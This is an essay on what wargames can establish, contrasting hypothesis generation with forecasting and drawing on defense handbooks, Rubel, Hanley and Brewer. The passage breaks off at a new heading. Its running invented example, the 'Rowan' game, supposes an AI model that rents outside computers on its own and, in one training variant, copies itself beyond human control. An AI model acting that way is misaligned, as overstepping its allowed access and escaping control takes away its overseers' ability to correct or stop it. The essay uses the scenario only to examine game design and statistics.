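# What Wargames Can Establish: Generating Hypotheses and Forecasting Outcomes

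## What a wargame is and what people claim from one

A wargame is a model of a conflict or crisis in which people play the decision-makers and no real forces move. The players' decisions change the course of events, and the players then have to respond to those changes. The modern form comes from Prussia. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), two officers, von Reiswitz father and son, developed a set of rules, and in 1824 the chief of the general staff saw the game and introduced it to the army. Other armed forces copied it for training and planning, and businesses, emergency services and universities now use it too. Some recent games are about advanced AI, including the loss of control over it. The conclusions anyone can draw from them depend on an older dispute about whether playing out a crisis can show how likely something is, or only that it could occur.

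The usual starting point is a definition by Peter Perla, an American analyst of naval wargames. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, adopts his definition of a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare in which no real forces operate, and in which the decisions of players on the opposing sides shape events and are shaped by them. The absence of real forces distinguishes a wargame from a field exercise. The effect of decisions on later events distinguishes it from a survey, in which officials might write down what they would do in a crisis without their answers changing what they face next. Sabin (2021), in *What Strategic Wargaming Can Teach Us*, cites a 2018 lecture in which Perla spoke more broadly of conflict or competition, which includes crises without any fighting.

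### The parts of a game

The Rowan game, an invented example, shows the parts of a wargame. A laboratory discovers that Rowan, its newest AI model, has used company money to rent computers outside the company, though nobody told it to. Four people play the laboratory's leadership and four play the government. An umpire plays everyone else and decides what Rowan does. The game has three moves, which cover the first six hours, the next two days and the following two weeks. At each move, the laboratory chooses whether to keep Rowan running, and each team chooses what to tell the other.

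The scenario is the situation in which play starts, including its background. Perla and Barrett (1985), in *An Introduction to Wargaming and Its Uses*, warn that it can have a significant, even overwhelming, effect on the decisions open to players. The Rowan scenario begins after the discovery, so playing it cannot show whether a laboratory would notice the rented computers.

The players make the decisions, and a move is a set of decisions that covers a stretch of game time. Game time has to pass so that players face the consequences of what they decide. Adjudication means deciding the results of the players' moves. For example, if the government orders the company that rents out the computers to cut Rowan off, someone or something must determine whether the order works and how fast. In the debrief after the game, players and observers go over what happened and why. Perla and Barrett compare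 this work to writing history, because the players' reasons are usually more informative than the final position. They also count objectives, data and mathematical models among the elements of a good game. A run is one complete playing of the game, from the opening scenario to the end.

A tabletop exercise is a looser kind of game than a wargame. Participants in assigned roles discuss how to respond to a scenario that the organizers have scripted and update as they go. Sabin complains that many so-called wargames are just large unstructured discussions. His test for a wargame is whether groups with conflicting goals play through unscripted rounds and have to deal with the results of the previous round. A Rowan exercise would fail this test if its second act stayed the same whatever the laboratory did in the first.

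Wargames differ most in how they settle results. In a free-form game, umpires judge results with few fixed rules. In a rigid game, the rules determine them, often with dice or a computer. The UK Ministry of Defence adds a semi-rigid method, in which an umpire may overrule the result the rules give, and a consensual one, in which players and adjudicators agree on the result. For example, a free-form umpire judging the order to cut Rowan off might consider how quickly such companies answer officials and announce that it took nine hours. In a rigid game, the designer might have given the order a two-in-three chance of succeeding within six hours by requiring a roll of three or more.

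Free-form play can handle almost any subject, but it depends heavily on the umpire. Sabin warns that umpires can be tempted to pick the most likely result at every step, which produces a story that is far too average and distorts any later count of outcomes. Suppose a crisis contains ten independent events, each with a 90 percent chance of going as expected. At least one will go differently in about 65 percent of such crises (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but in none of that umpire's games. An umpire who prefers the worst plausible result, to test the players, makes bad outcomes look too common.

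### Game theory and simulation

In game theory, an analyst lists the parties, their options and how much each party values each outcome, then derives, without anyone playing, what parties who pursue those values would choose. *Gaming* (Brewer, 1974), a paper for the Rand Corporation, discusses game theory under the heading of analytic models, which consider few variables, are easy to manipulate and often produce a single number. A game theorist could treat the Rowan case by assigning the laboratory a gain from keeping its model running and a loss if the government finds out, then solving for the point at which disclosure becomes the laboratory's better option. Anyone can recheck the derivation, but a human team may do something the analyst did not list, which is a large part of the reason for using human players.

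A computer simulation without players can include far more variables than a payoff table and can run thousands of times overnight. Rubel holds that such a simulation is not in itself a wargame, because a wargame requires human players, though computers may assist them. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* likewise classifies an activity as computer-assisted analysis when an automated system makes the decisions. In 1985, long before language models, Perla and Barrett looked at work at Rand to replace the human decision-maker with artificial intelligence programs, and they suggested that it might grow into a new but related tool. Usage has never been uniform, though, and Brewer allows for games that are "wholly computerized." A program that takes a role a human would have played is a simulated player. What the results of a game full of simulated players can support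 matters more than whether the game is called a wargame.

### Five kinds of claim

Suppose a group plays the Rowan game ten times, with new players each time, and publishes a report. The report could contain any of the following sentences, ordered from the weakest claim to the strongest.

1. This can happen: "A laboratory that finds its model acting outside its instructions can decide to keep the model running."
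2. This option or gap exists: "The government has no office that takes a laboratory's report at night."
3. This cause can lead to that effect: "A threat to seize the laboratory's computers can lead the laboratory to stop sharing its records."
4. This happened in *k* of *n* runs: "The laboratory kept Rowan running throughout the first move in 7 of 10 runs."
5. This has probability *p* in the world: "A real laboratory that makes such a discovery will, with 70 percent probability, keep its model running for the next six hours."

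The sentence about what a laboratory can do is a possibility claim. One run may be enough to support it if people who know laboratories find the players' behavior believable. Ten runs in which every team shut Rowan down would not refute it.

People can often check a gap without the game, for example by telephoning the government at night. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally and could not just expect it to arrive. He rightly regards that knowledge as unconditional, because the requirement already existed before the agency discovered it by playing.

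Causal claims need more evidence than a single run provides. One run gives the order of events (the threat came, then the records stopped) and the reasons the laboratory team offers in the debrief. Comparing runs that differ only in whether the threat is made would give stronger evidence, though only about these players in this scenario. Evidence from outside the game can also confirm what play suggests. During the Second World War, a Royal Navy unit used games to work out how German submarines were attacking convoys at night. The games suggested that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships rather than firing from beyond the edge of the convoy, and the UK Ministry of Defence recounts that this was correct.

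"7 of 10 runs" is a conditional frequency, meaning how often an outcome occurs across runs given that scenario, those rules and those players. It is hard to dispute as a record of those runs, but ten is a small sample. Even if the runs are independent, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the game's long-run rate is about 35 to 93 percent. More runs would narrow that interval but would not make the scenario any more like a real laboratory.

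The last sentence on the list is a claim about likelihood, which a count of runs can't establish on its own. The claim also depends on the premise that the players, the pressures on them and the umpire's rulings resemble their real counterparts closely enough in whatever drives the choice. This premise is easy to leave out because 7 of 10 and 70 percent look like the same number.

### What would make it a forecast

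A method becomes a forecasting tool when someone uses it to assign a probability to a question that events will settle, and then scores the result. The Rowan report so far does none of this. The statement "Laboratories may hesitate" could not be shown false by any particular date. A usable question would be "When a laboratory next publishes an account of such an incident, will the account show that the model was still running six hours after the discovery?" The organizers would also need to name in advance who will judge the answer and by when.

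Most games have purposes other than forecasting. Brewer separates forecasting from contingency planning, citing his colleague Martin Shubik's observation that a forecaster may want accuracy for its own sake, whether or not the forecast matters to anybody. A contingency planner may care a great deal about an unlikely event. Such a planner doesn't need a score for forecast accuracy, but also has no grounds for quoting odds.

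One way to score forecasts is by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and results. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures accuracy question by question. For yes-or-no questions it is usually the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

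Suppose the organizers use their 7 of 10 as a probability and forecast 0.7 for each of ten later incidents. If the laboratory keeps its model running in seven of them, each of those adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each of the other three adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. If the laboratory does so in only two, the same forecast from the same runs of the game scores (2 × 0.09 + 8 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.41, which is much worse.

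Calibration alone is a modest achievement, because a forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell the incidents apart. If an event happens in seven of ten incidents, a forecaster who gave it a 0.7 chance in every one is perfectly calibrated. So is a rival who gave it 0.8 in five incidents, where it happened four times, and 0.6 in the other five, where it happened three times. But the rival could partly tell the incidents apart, and so has a slightly better Brier score (0.20 against 0.21, where lower is better). Testing either skill takes many settled questions, and crises of one particular kind seldom occur in large numbers.

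### The dispute

Those who reject likelihood claims would do so even if a wargame were run many times. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that a wargame can show that something is plausible but cannot definitively predict that it is probable, and Perla and Barrett write that no wargame will show that a new tactic has a 90 percent chance of success. Sabin makes the strongest form of the argument. He argues that replaying one design many times gives better statistics about how that design operates, but doesn't establish whether those statistics apply to the real world. Repetition may even do harm, because a designer who holds everything else constant to get a clean count removes the complications that made the game worth playing. Sabin would prefer a series of different games, each with its own flaws.

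The other side accepts that a single run is an anecdote, since different players might have reversed the result. But repeated, structured play at least shows which results are common under stated conditions and which change when a condition changes. Researchers built *Signal*, a simple rigid game about nuclear weapons, for this purpose, and people have played it thousands of times. Rubel denies that a wargame can truly predict, but grants that simple games run many times within experiments on command and control have produced valid statistical data. There is also some evidence that role play helps with forecasting. The UK Ministry of Defence cites a 2005 article by K. C. Green for the view that it predicts decisions in conflicts better than a single expert or game theory does. Officials will act on some estimate of the odds whether or not anyone has played a game. If a frequency from careful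 play is offered as evidence and scored like any other forecast, it only has to improve on their intuition. Both sides accept that play can reveal possibilities and gaps. They disagree about whether frequencies in a game correspond to those in the real world, and whether anyone could gather enough real cases to find out.

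## What defense doctrine says wargames are for

Western armed forces have published several handbooks on wargaming, and forecasting is not among the main purposes they list. *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook* (Markley, 2015) describes how the US Army War College plans and runs games for senior officials. The UK Ministry of Defence published its handbook in 2017, and NATO Allied Command Transformation published one in 2023. The English edition of the German armed forces' *Wargaming Handbook*, from the Bundeswehr Doctrine Centre, is dated 2024. The term "doctrine" applies only loosely to some of these handbooks. Markley's carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the War College or the Army, and NATO's carries one that it is not an official NATO publication.

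These doctrines all draw partly on a distinction that Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College made in 1966. He wrote that a game can give commanders either experience in making decisions or information for making them, and he advised designers to choose one as the primary objective. NATO Allied Command Transformation similarly distinguishes learning games, in which players learn from their own decisions, from analytic games, in which other people learn from the players' decisions.

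But "information" covers two different purposes. A sponsor may want to find problems that nobody has listed yet, or to test an existing plan. NATO classes both as analysis, while the UK Ministry of Defence calls all analytical wargaming "discovery". The two support different claims, so it is better to count three purposes: education, discovery and analysis.

### Education

An educational game succeeds if its players get better at their work. The Bundeswehr developed one such game, HyDRA, in 2022 with students on its general staff course. Players face a hybrid attack (one that mixes military and non-military means) on a Bundeswehr agency. The game uses a flexible script of invented incidents, which don't have to be typical of real attacks as long as the players understand such attacks better afterwards.

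The Bundeswehr Doctrine Centre suggests checking whether players have learned something by having them play again, since those who have should decide better the second time. But they will also remember the scenario, so a new one that calls for the same skill would be a fairer test. Either test supports a claim about the players, for example that these officers now ask for outside help sooner than they did last month. If a whole class makes the same mistake, the instructors have also found a gap in their teaching.

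The UK Ministry of Defence wants games to be "safe to fail", and cites an Israeli view that trainees have to fail and be surprised in order to learn. But this safety makes it harder to use the same games to study how officials behave under pressure. Sabin points out that games without real stakes have difficulty representing fear and the instinct for self-preservation, and that players of shooting games are notoriously reckless for this reason. An official may make a bold decision in a training game only because failure there has no serious consequences.

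### Discovery

In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson of the British Army ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, a shortage of transports left only 22 operating by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the result led Britain to rework its plans for mobilization and the crossing.

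This is a strong example of discovery because the game revealed a problem its sponsors had missed, and they could check it against the real supply of ships. One game was enough because the shortage existed independently of the game, just as the rule about requesting federal help existed independently of Rubel's homeland security game.

Surprise is a less reliable sign of success. In his foreword to the Bundeswehr handbook, General Carsten Breuer, Germany's chief of defence, says he used the Prussian method when he headed the federal government's crisis team during the coronavirus pandemic. The team played through the next wave of infections, and he writes that the findings surprised even the experts, but he doesn't describe them. A badly designed game can surprise experts too, and the UK Ministry of Defence warns that players will learn false lessons from a game that overstates or understates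 the consequences of an event.

A discovery made in a wargame can therefore support a claim that something is possible or that a plan has a gap, once someone has checked the discovery. Failing to find a possibility or a gap doesn't show that none exists. Even if Grierson's players had crossed the Channel on schedule, the plan could still have been bad.

### Analysis

An analytical game, in the narrower sense, begins with a question that someone needs answered. At the War College, Markley has the team start about 100 days before the game by writing a problem statement, a purpose, objectives and research questions. In his worked example, the problem is that American interests in Afghanistan after 2014 are poorly understood, and one research question is which policies would serve those interests, given what Afghanistan's neighbors want. In games where an umpire judges results, analysts record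 what the players decide, why, and what follows.

The game succeeds if the sponsor gets a usable answer and the reasons for it. Markley directs the analysis at what drives decisions "rather than the specific outcomes" of a particular scenario. On this view, the most valuable line in a report might be "the team refused the offer because it expected a leak", which would be much more useful than the final position on the map. The UK government's *The Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub and the Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework* instead emphasizes collecting data for later analysis. That framework began as part of a bid by the arms company BAE Systems, so it partly reflects a supplier's view of what customers should want.

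Outsiders may have trouble checking the reasons. War College games normally run under a non-attribution rule, so reports do not link comments to the people who made them. When the rule applies, the staff destroy any audio recordings once they release the results. These practices probably make officials more candid, but they also leave later readers dependent on what the report's author chose to include.

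In 2014 and 2015, the RAND Corporation and the US military ran a well-known series of analytical games about a Russian invasion of the Baltic states. One question was how long the NATO forces stationed there could hold out. According to the Bundeswehr Doctrine Centre, the result was that those forces would "most likely be overrun within a few days", and NATO then decided to send reinforcements.

The games showed that, with those forces and under those rules, the defense collapsed quickly, for reasons that military planners could inspect. NATO could act on that finding without estimating how likely Russia was to invade. The phrase "most likely" extends the finding to a real war. That claim is easier to defend here than it would be for a political crisis, because so much depends on distances and troop numbers. Sabin thinks games often work best in such cases, where physics sets most of the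 limits and the designer only has to describe what each side's equipment can do.

### Statements on prediction

The UK Ministry of Defence states most plainly that "wargames are not predictive", out of concern that readers will draw false lessons from a single run. It adds that several games, perhaps with different scenarios, starting conditions or players, allow "more robust conclusions", but it does not say whether those conclusions could include how likely an outcome is.

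NATO Allied Command Transformation adopted the British list of limitations and added its own commentary. It says wargames "should not be used alone to predict probable or likely outcomes". The word "alone" leaves room for using a game as one input to a forecast. NATO also considers meaningful quantitative results difficult to get from games by themselves without considerable time and money, an objection that could weaken if games became faster and less expensive to run.

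The German position is less clear. The Bundeswehr Doctrine Centre warns against results "falsely thought to predict the future", but it also claims, without argument, that wargaming data "can be generalised", unlike data from case studies and survey experiments. This claim fits poorly with the observation, in the same paragraph, that players who already know the situation decide differently the second time, because it means that repeated runs with the same team are not independent observations.

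Markley's handbook contains no warning about prediction. He calls a wargame "a tool for exploring and informing human decision-making." His alternative futures game comes closest to forecasting. Players start from two or more imagined futures and work backward to the signs that each might be emerging. Toward the end, they may choose the future they find most plausible. Their choice may be worth having, since they are informed and have just spent time on the question, but it comes without a probability that anyone could score.

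US joint doctrine also starts with the players. Joint Publication 5-0, on planning, defines wargames as "representations of conflict or competition in a synthetic environment", and Perla used nearly the same words in his 2018 lecture. An article from CIMSEC, the Center for International Maritime Security, quotes the definition to counter what it describes as a widespread belief in the Department of Defense that wargames are computer simulations for producing numbers.

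The British handbook calls wargames "not predictive", but its case histories credit Grierson's game with anticipating Germany's war plan and the Royal Navy's wartime convoy games with having "successfully predicted" the acoustic torpedo and the wolfpack, a group of submarines attacking together. The wolfpack is a poor example of prediction, because German submarines had attacked in packs since 1940 and the unit that ran the games opened in 1942.

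Another of its cases is Admiral Chester Nimitz's 1950 remark about the US Navy's games before the war with Japan. He said that so many people had played that war in so many ways that nothing in it came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. This is impressive as preparation but weak as evidence of forecasting, because games played in that many ways will contain most of what later happens along with much that never does, and Nimitz didn't say how much of what the games contained never happened.

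When an analytical game leads planners to change their plans, it often becomes impossible to find out whether the game's outcome would have come true. In Grierson's game, France fell before British troops could intervene. In 1914 they arrived in time and France held, but by then Britain had changed its plans, partly because of the game. His result was neither right nor wrong as a forecast, since the conditions it assumed no longer existed. The Baltic games have the same problem.

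### Shubik's six purposes

An older and broader list of purposes does include forecasting. Brewer reports that Martin Shubik, his collaborator on a survey of military gaming, distinguished six purposes for games: teaching, training, experimentation, entertainment, therapy and diagnosis, and operations. Operational games are those that organizations use in their own work, mostly in the military and diplomacy. The eight applications under that heading include forecasting, planning, brainstorming and cross-checking other methods. Brewer thought forecasting deserved more attention than it got.

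Unlike the handbooks' lists, this one usefully separates experimentation from operations. A researcher who builds an experimental game wants to test a theory, and so needs tight control and enough runs to compare, while an official wants help with a current problem. NATO treats hypothesis testing as part of analysis, for which a single well-run game might seem enough. Brewer also thought that the standard for judging a game should depend on its purpose, and that nobody should judge a teaching game as harshly as an experimental one.

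Shubik's operational heading can also cover uses that sponsors seldom advertise, such as advocacy and getting to know rivals and colleagues. Brewer observed that the highest American officials tended to join political-military games soon after a new administration took office and then lost interest. He suspected that they cared as much about each other's personal styles as about the scenario. The Bundeswehr Doctrine Centre treats advocacy as a fault. It admits that military planners often choose a course of action first and wargame it afterwards, merely to legitimize the decision. In the final report, such a game may look exactly like analysis. To tell the difference, a reader needs to know when the sponsor made the decision, which may not be in the report.

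### When a game changes purpose

Most wargames serve more than one purpose. The Royal Navy's convoy unit worked out enemy tactics and trained officers about to go to sea, and it did both well. Problems arise when someone later quotes a result without saying which purpose it served.

The convoy games show how easily a claim can be exaggerated in retelling. In the British account, the first games correctly explained what German submarines were already doing at night. The Bundeswehr Doctrine Centre cites that account but says the games indicated that the best way to attack would be at night and from inside the convoy, "which is exactly what happened". This version, probably unintentionally, presents an explanation of attacks already under way as a forecast.

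A training game can produce a misleading statistic. Suppose a government adapts the Rowan game to train its duty officers. The trainers want them to practice what to do when their first order fails, so in every run the company that rents out the computers ignores the order to cut Rowan off. This is sensible teaching, and Sabin compares such choices to flight simulators, where pilots face several system failures at once. Twelve teams play, and in nine runs Rowan copies itself out of reach. A year later, a briefing paper states that AI escaped human control in 75 percent of government wargames.

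Suppose the trainers had kept the earlier rule, which gave the order a two-in-three chance of working, and that Rowan never escapes when the order works. If the teams played as well as before, the expected share of escapes would be 1/3 × 9/12, or 25 percent. The difference between 75 and 25 percent comes entirely from a decision about what the officers needed to practice. The 25 percent isn't an estimate for the real world either, because a designer made up the two-in-three chance. The training game shows only that three of twelve teams still contained Rowan after a failed first order, and the trainers would want to know what those three did.

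## The argument that games reveal but cannot predict

The handbooks warn against using games to predict but don't explain at length why games can't do so. The fullest explanation comes from Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College. He thought wargaming was still a craft, with no agreed way to tell a sound result from "valid-looking garbage". He tried to supply one by asking what kind of knowledge a game produces.

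### From useful knowledge to "indicative" knowledge

Rubel starts from a theory in which people build simplified mental models of the world to solve problems, and a model is valid if it helps solve them. By this standard, a subway map is valid for changing trains, even though its distances are wrong. Likewise, a wargame is valid if it leaves someone better able to handle the problem it is about, whether or not it reproduces war.

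The next step in the argument is that some problems can be solved with more confidence than others. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge with great confidence because the formulas, measurements and materials are all reliable. An opinion survey deserves less confidence because it samples a population. Answers from game theory depend on how much freedom the opponent really has. War allows even less confidence, because so many things matter, and people understand so few of them, that nobody can write the problem down completely.

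For such problems Rubel adopts a principle from the 1991 dissertation of John Hanley, an American operations researcher, that a weakly structured problem calls for a weakly structured tool. An umpire can deal with moves that an equation leaves out because nobody foresaw them. But because a game is weakly structured, what people learn from it depends on the scenario, the players and the rulings, and somebody has to judge whether it applies elsewhere.

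Rubel calls the knowledge gained from wargames "indicative". At its best, a game indicates what is possible in a situation and which causes might have which effects. It does not show how often each outcome would occur, which is why he holds that a wargame "can never be truly predictive".

Indicative knowledge can still be very valuable. In the 1920s and 1930s, games at the Naval War College repeatedly showed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to relieve the Philippines would need island bases on the way. According to Rubel, the navy took years to fully give up on sailing there directly from Pearl Harbor. As with the Baltic games, officers could have acted on the lesson without estimating how likely a war was.

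### Hanley's five levels of indeterminacy

Hanley uses "indeterminacy" to mean what people don't know about how a problem starts or how their actions will affect it. Rubel sets out Hanley's five levels of indeterminacy, which can be illustrated with a convoy and a submarine.

- No indeterminacy: the convoy has 300 nautical miles to go at a steady 10 knots, so it will arrive in 30 hours.
- Statistical indeterminacy: nobody knows where the submarine is, but earlier sightings give a 60 percent chance that it is in the northern half of the area. The navy can plan its search around those odds.
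- Stochastic indeterminacy: an escort has found the submarine and attacks it. Everyone knows the starting positions, but such an attack succeeds only one time in four.
- Strategic indeterminacy: the convoy can go north or south, and the submarine can wait in the north or the south. The result depends on two independent choices, and each captain has to think about what the other will do.
- Structural indeterminacy: the submarine belongs to a country that is not yet at war. Nobody outside knows who there can authorize an attack, what its leaders would regard as a provocation, or whether they care about the convoy at all.

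The last level, structural uncertainty, is the one that makes prediction difficult. A 60 percent chance that the submarine is in the north makes sense because the places it could be are known. Under structural uncertainty, important elements are missing or misunderstood, so nobody has a complete list of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, compares wargames with the computer simulations of whole campaigns that the Pentagon relies on. A simulation has to treat everything unknown as statistical, so its builders must put numbers even on matters they don't understand. A wargame can leave some of those matters to the players and umpires. Having numbers for everything does not guarantee a good forecast. Models predicted 30,000 American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War, and there were roughly 300. Hanley observes that people still accept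 predictions from computer models much more readily than those from games.

Most games contain several of these levels of indeterminacy, which limits how far the argument applies. In the Baltic games, distances involved no indeterminacy, the effects of weapons were partly statistical, and Russia's decision whether to invade was structurally indeterminate.

### The branching argument

Another argument against prediction is that a crisis involves many decisions, and a forecast of the whole course of events has to get all of them right. Suppose an analyst uses a game to forecast ten decisions, and each forecast independently has an 80 percent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. With twenty decisions, it falls to about 1 percent. To have an even chance of getting all ten right, the analyst would need to be right about 93 percent of the time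 on each.

The number of possibilities grows even faster with military units. Hanley considers a battle with three units on each side, in which any unit may or may not engage any enemy unit and each engagement may or may not succeed. This battle has 2³⁶ possible states, or about 69 billion. With twelve units on each side, he says, a computer that filled the universe and had been calculating for longer than the universe has existed could not get through all the states, even ignoring the order in which the units fight.

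These numbers are weaker evidence against prediction than they look. If each of the ten decisions is a choice between two options, there are 1,024 possible courses of events, and someone tossing coins would pick the right one about 0.1 percent of the time. The analyst who is right 11 percent of the time does about 110 times better. A huge number of possible states also doesn't always prevent prediction. The air in a room has far more possible states than any battle, but its pressure is easy to predict because nobody needs to know what each molecule is doing.

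People also rarely need a forecast of the whole course of events. Suppose the analyst predicts that leaders will choose the milder option in all ten decisions and so avoid war. If war breaks out only when they choose the harsher option at least six times, the forecast of peace will be right more than 99 percent of the time, but it will be right only 11 percent of the time if a single harsh choice is enough. The analyst is equally skilled in both cases, so the branching argument matters most in crises where one decision can start a war.

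The 11 percent figure also depends on the assumption that the forecasts are independent. If the same leader makes all ten decisions, an analyst who understands that leader may get everything right, and one who does not may get everything wrong. In that extreme case, the whole forecast is right 80 percent of the time. But after one early mistake, the real crisis may move into circumstances the game never covered, leaving the later forecasts about decisions nobody faces. The 11 percent illustrates how errors can multiply, but it does not estimate how well any real game would do.

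### Three meanings of "not predictive"

The statement that games are not predictive could mean that they can't identify which outcome will occur, that they can't provide probabilities, or that they provide no information about what will happen. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and the arguments above support some of these meanings much more strongly than others.

These arguments give good reason to deny that games can make point predictions. A game can't establish that a laboratory will shut its model down on the second day, at least when that depends on people and pressures that nobody understands. Few advocates of wargaming claim otherwise.

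The case against probabilities is narrower. Rubel describes a board game at the Naval War College in which a small Red force badly damaged a larger Blue fleet after four or five lucky rolls. Red needed a one or a two on a ten-sided die to score a hit, so the chance of five hits in a row was 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. He thinks the real chance of so many unmodeled factors all favoring the weaker side is probably far smaller. He grants that many runs would show how rare the result was, but Sabin's objection that repetition only measures the game's design would still apply.

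He also objects to counting results across different games. Suppose several ships of the same new type sink in each of two games. The sponsors of the first game were studying those ships, but the sponsors of the second were studying how commanders handle reports, and the umpires sank ships to give the commanders something to report. It would be a mistake to add up the losses as evidence of a weakness in the ships. These examples show that a game's results don't directly give a probability, but an informed person may still use the game to help estimate one.

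Rubel himself rejects the claim that games provide no information about what will happen. He reasons that if decisions can shape events, someone who understands the situation should choose better than someone who guesses, and that valid knowledge "is predictive to that extent". He also defines a right decision as one whose likely outcome brings the benefits the decision-maker wants, and identifying such a decision requires some view of what is likely.

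Any advice drawn from a game contains a forecast. Suppose the Rowan report recommends that laboratories tell the government within six hours. This makes sense only if a good result is more probable when they report early than late. The report doesn't need to state either probability, but it does need to be right about which is larger. Some advice relies on an even weaker forecast. A list of night telephone numbers takes so little effort to compile that it is worth having even for an unlikely emergency, provided it would help.

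A single run could also give an official good reason to change her estimate of the odds. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that real laboratories usually conceal such incidents, and then sees the laboratory team conceal one. She believes a team would do this 60 percent of the time if real laboratories usually conceal incidents, and 40 percent of the time if they usually don't. Her estimate should rise from 50 to 60 percent (0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4)). It should stay the same only if concealment in the game were equally likely in both cases, which Rubel's argument does not show.

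His argument gives her a reason to doubt the 60 and the 40, which are guesses about how closely the game resembles the world. Nobody has compared enough of these games with real incidents to measure either number. She may be right to revise her opinion a little, but a report would mislead readers if it presented her new estimate of 60 percent as a finding of the game.

One way around the problem is to define a good game without mentioning prediction. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), from a working group that included Hanley and Perla, gives necessary but insufficient conditions for a valid game: the sponsor's objectives suit gaming and drive the design, the players follow the design, the reporting is honest and complete, and the sponsor accepts the game as valid. A game could meet all these conditions and still mislead its sponsor about the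 future.

*Might Wargaming be Another Instance* (2024), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, treats wargames as thought experiments. It argues that a game's validity depends on whether decisions faithfully reflect the players' understanding of the situation, not on whether those decisions would succeed. This is a sensible standard for studying how players think, but it doesn't help an official decide whether to do what the players did.

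### The case for prediction

In his 1974 paper on gaming and forecasting, Brewer agrees that games generally can't identify a single most likely outcome, with its exact time and size. But he thinks this kind of forecasting suits dice and horse races better than international affairs. He prefers a broader notion of projection, or working out what might happen in a particular setting if nobody intervenes, if people try various plausible interventions, and if they settle on one. For Rowan, that would mean playing the crisis with a passive government, then with governments that negotiate or threaten, and finally with the policy officials actually favor.

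Brewer thinks games can help show which events matter most, how they affect each other, and what range of outcomes is feasible and probable. He would combine them with other methods, and he quotes a procedure from the political scientist Harold Lasswell. Analysts first extrapolate trends to find where conflict is likely, then estimate the outcomes from what they know about how events are connected, and check those estimates against the judgment of informed observers. A game could contribute at the later stages, when the trends have come into conflict and people have to respond.

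The weak point is the word "probable". A game can widen the range of outcomes that planners consider feasible. The usual argument for this is Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. But ranking those outcomes by probability takes more evidence. Brewer also says that demanding strict empirical validation of projections is somewhat out of place, because their purpose is to explore. But a projection that no event could count against is not a forecast. Later in the same paper, he proposes that researchers compare past games with what happened and sort the good forecasters from the bad. This would be the right way to replace the official's guesses of 60 and 40 with measurements.

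*Just What are Wargames Good For?* (2010), a blog post, recounts a war college roundtable at which a "distinguished practitioner" said that wargames were good predictive tools. The blogger replies that even a perfect copy of the world could not predict an adversary, because people have free will and can be creative. Free will is a poor objection to probabilistic forecasts, since insurers forecast car accidents quite well even though drivers have free will. Creativity is a better objection, because a commander who invents a tactic does something that past data don't contain and that perhaps no player thought of.

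StrategyPage's *Winning* proposes that designers replay past battles with the commanders' actual decisions, adjust the numbers until the game gives the historical result, and only then let players choose freely. It argues that "If you can predict the past, you can predict the future." This doesn't follow, because a designer with enough numbers to adjust can make a game fit almost any set of battles. It would be better to adjust the game on ten battles and then test it on five others. Even this would only test the combat rules, since the commanders' decisions come from the historical record. It wouldn't show that players decide as real commanders do, which is harder to establish.

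Hanley has the best historical evidence that games can predict. He lists games that preceded real operations, from the Russo-Japanese War to the Tet offensive in Vietnam, and says that almost all of them accurately predicted factors behind later success. He quotes the explanation that people often find the same solutions to similar problems, so a realistic game "may predict the future", or at least some aspects of it.

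In one of his examples, from February 1990, a study group working for the head of the US Navy played out an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, six months before the real one. The group correctly anticipated that the United States would need unusual coalition partners, would have trouble transporting its forces, and would have too few precision weapons on its deployed ships. In the game, Iraqi troops also advanced into Saudi Arabia toward the oil fields, which did not happen. When the group briefed senior officials in March, many showed no interest because they regarded Iran as the likely enemy.

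The invasion was part of the game's scenario, so the game forecast only what the United States would need if Iraq invaded. Most of that conditional forecast was right, which is impressive, and it is the kind of prediction that Rubel's concession allows.

It is much harder to say how often games do this well. Neither Hanley's list nor Nimitz's remark about the games before the war with Japan includes a count of the games that pointed to the wrong factors. The eight tabletop games that US officers ran before Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive might belong in such a count. Halstead notes in *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars* that Ukrainian officials later judged them unsuccessful, though some wargamers dispute that reading.

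Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming program at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, takes a position in between. She thinks wargames can help people understand human behavior in rare or unpredictable situations without necessarily predicting the future. She is cautious in her *Financial Times* essay of March 2023, "Can war games really help us predict who will win a conflict?", and Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame SITREP 230322 N5/N7 Plans/Design* (2023), a post on a wargaming blog, quotes her as writing that wargames "are not crystal balls". An interviewer for the Hoover Institution, however, suggested to her that the Sigma games, which American officials began playing in 1962, were prescient about Vietnam.

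She also says that a game about who would win a war over Taiwan should be believable, have players with the right expertise and backgrounds, control bias in its scenario and rules, and collect good data. It should also have enough players and repetitions to reach realistic conclusions. This last requirement would make little sense if games carried no information about likelihood, so she seems to object to certainty, especially from a single game. She adds that games at American think tanks suggested a Taiwan war would have no clear winner, which fits other analysis. That agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the other analysis does not share the games' assumptions about weapons and leaders.

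### Where the behavior is real

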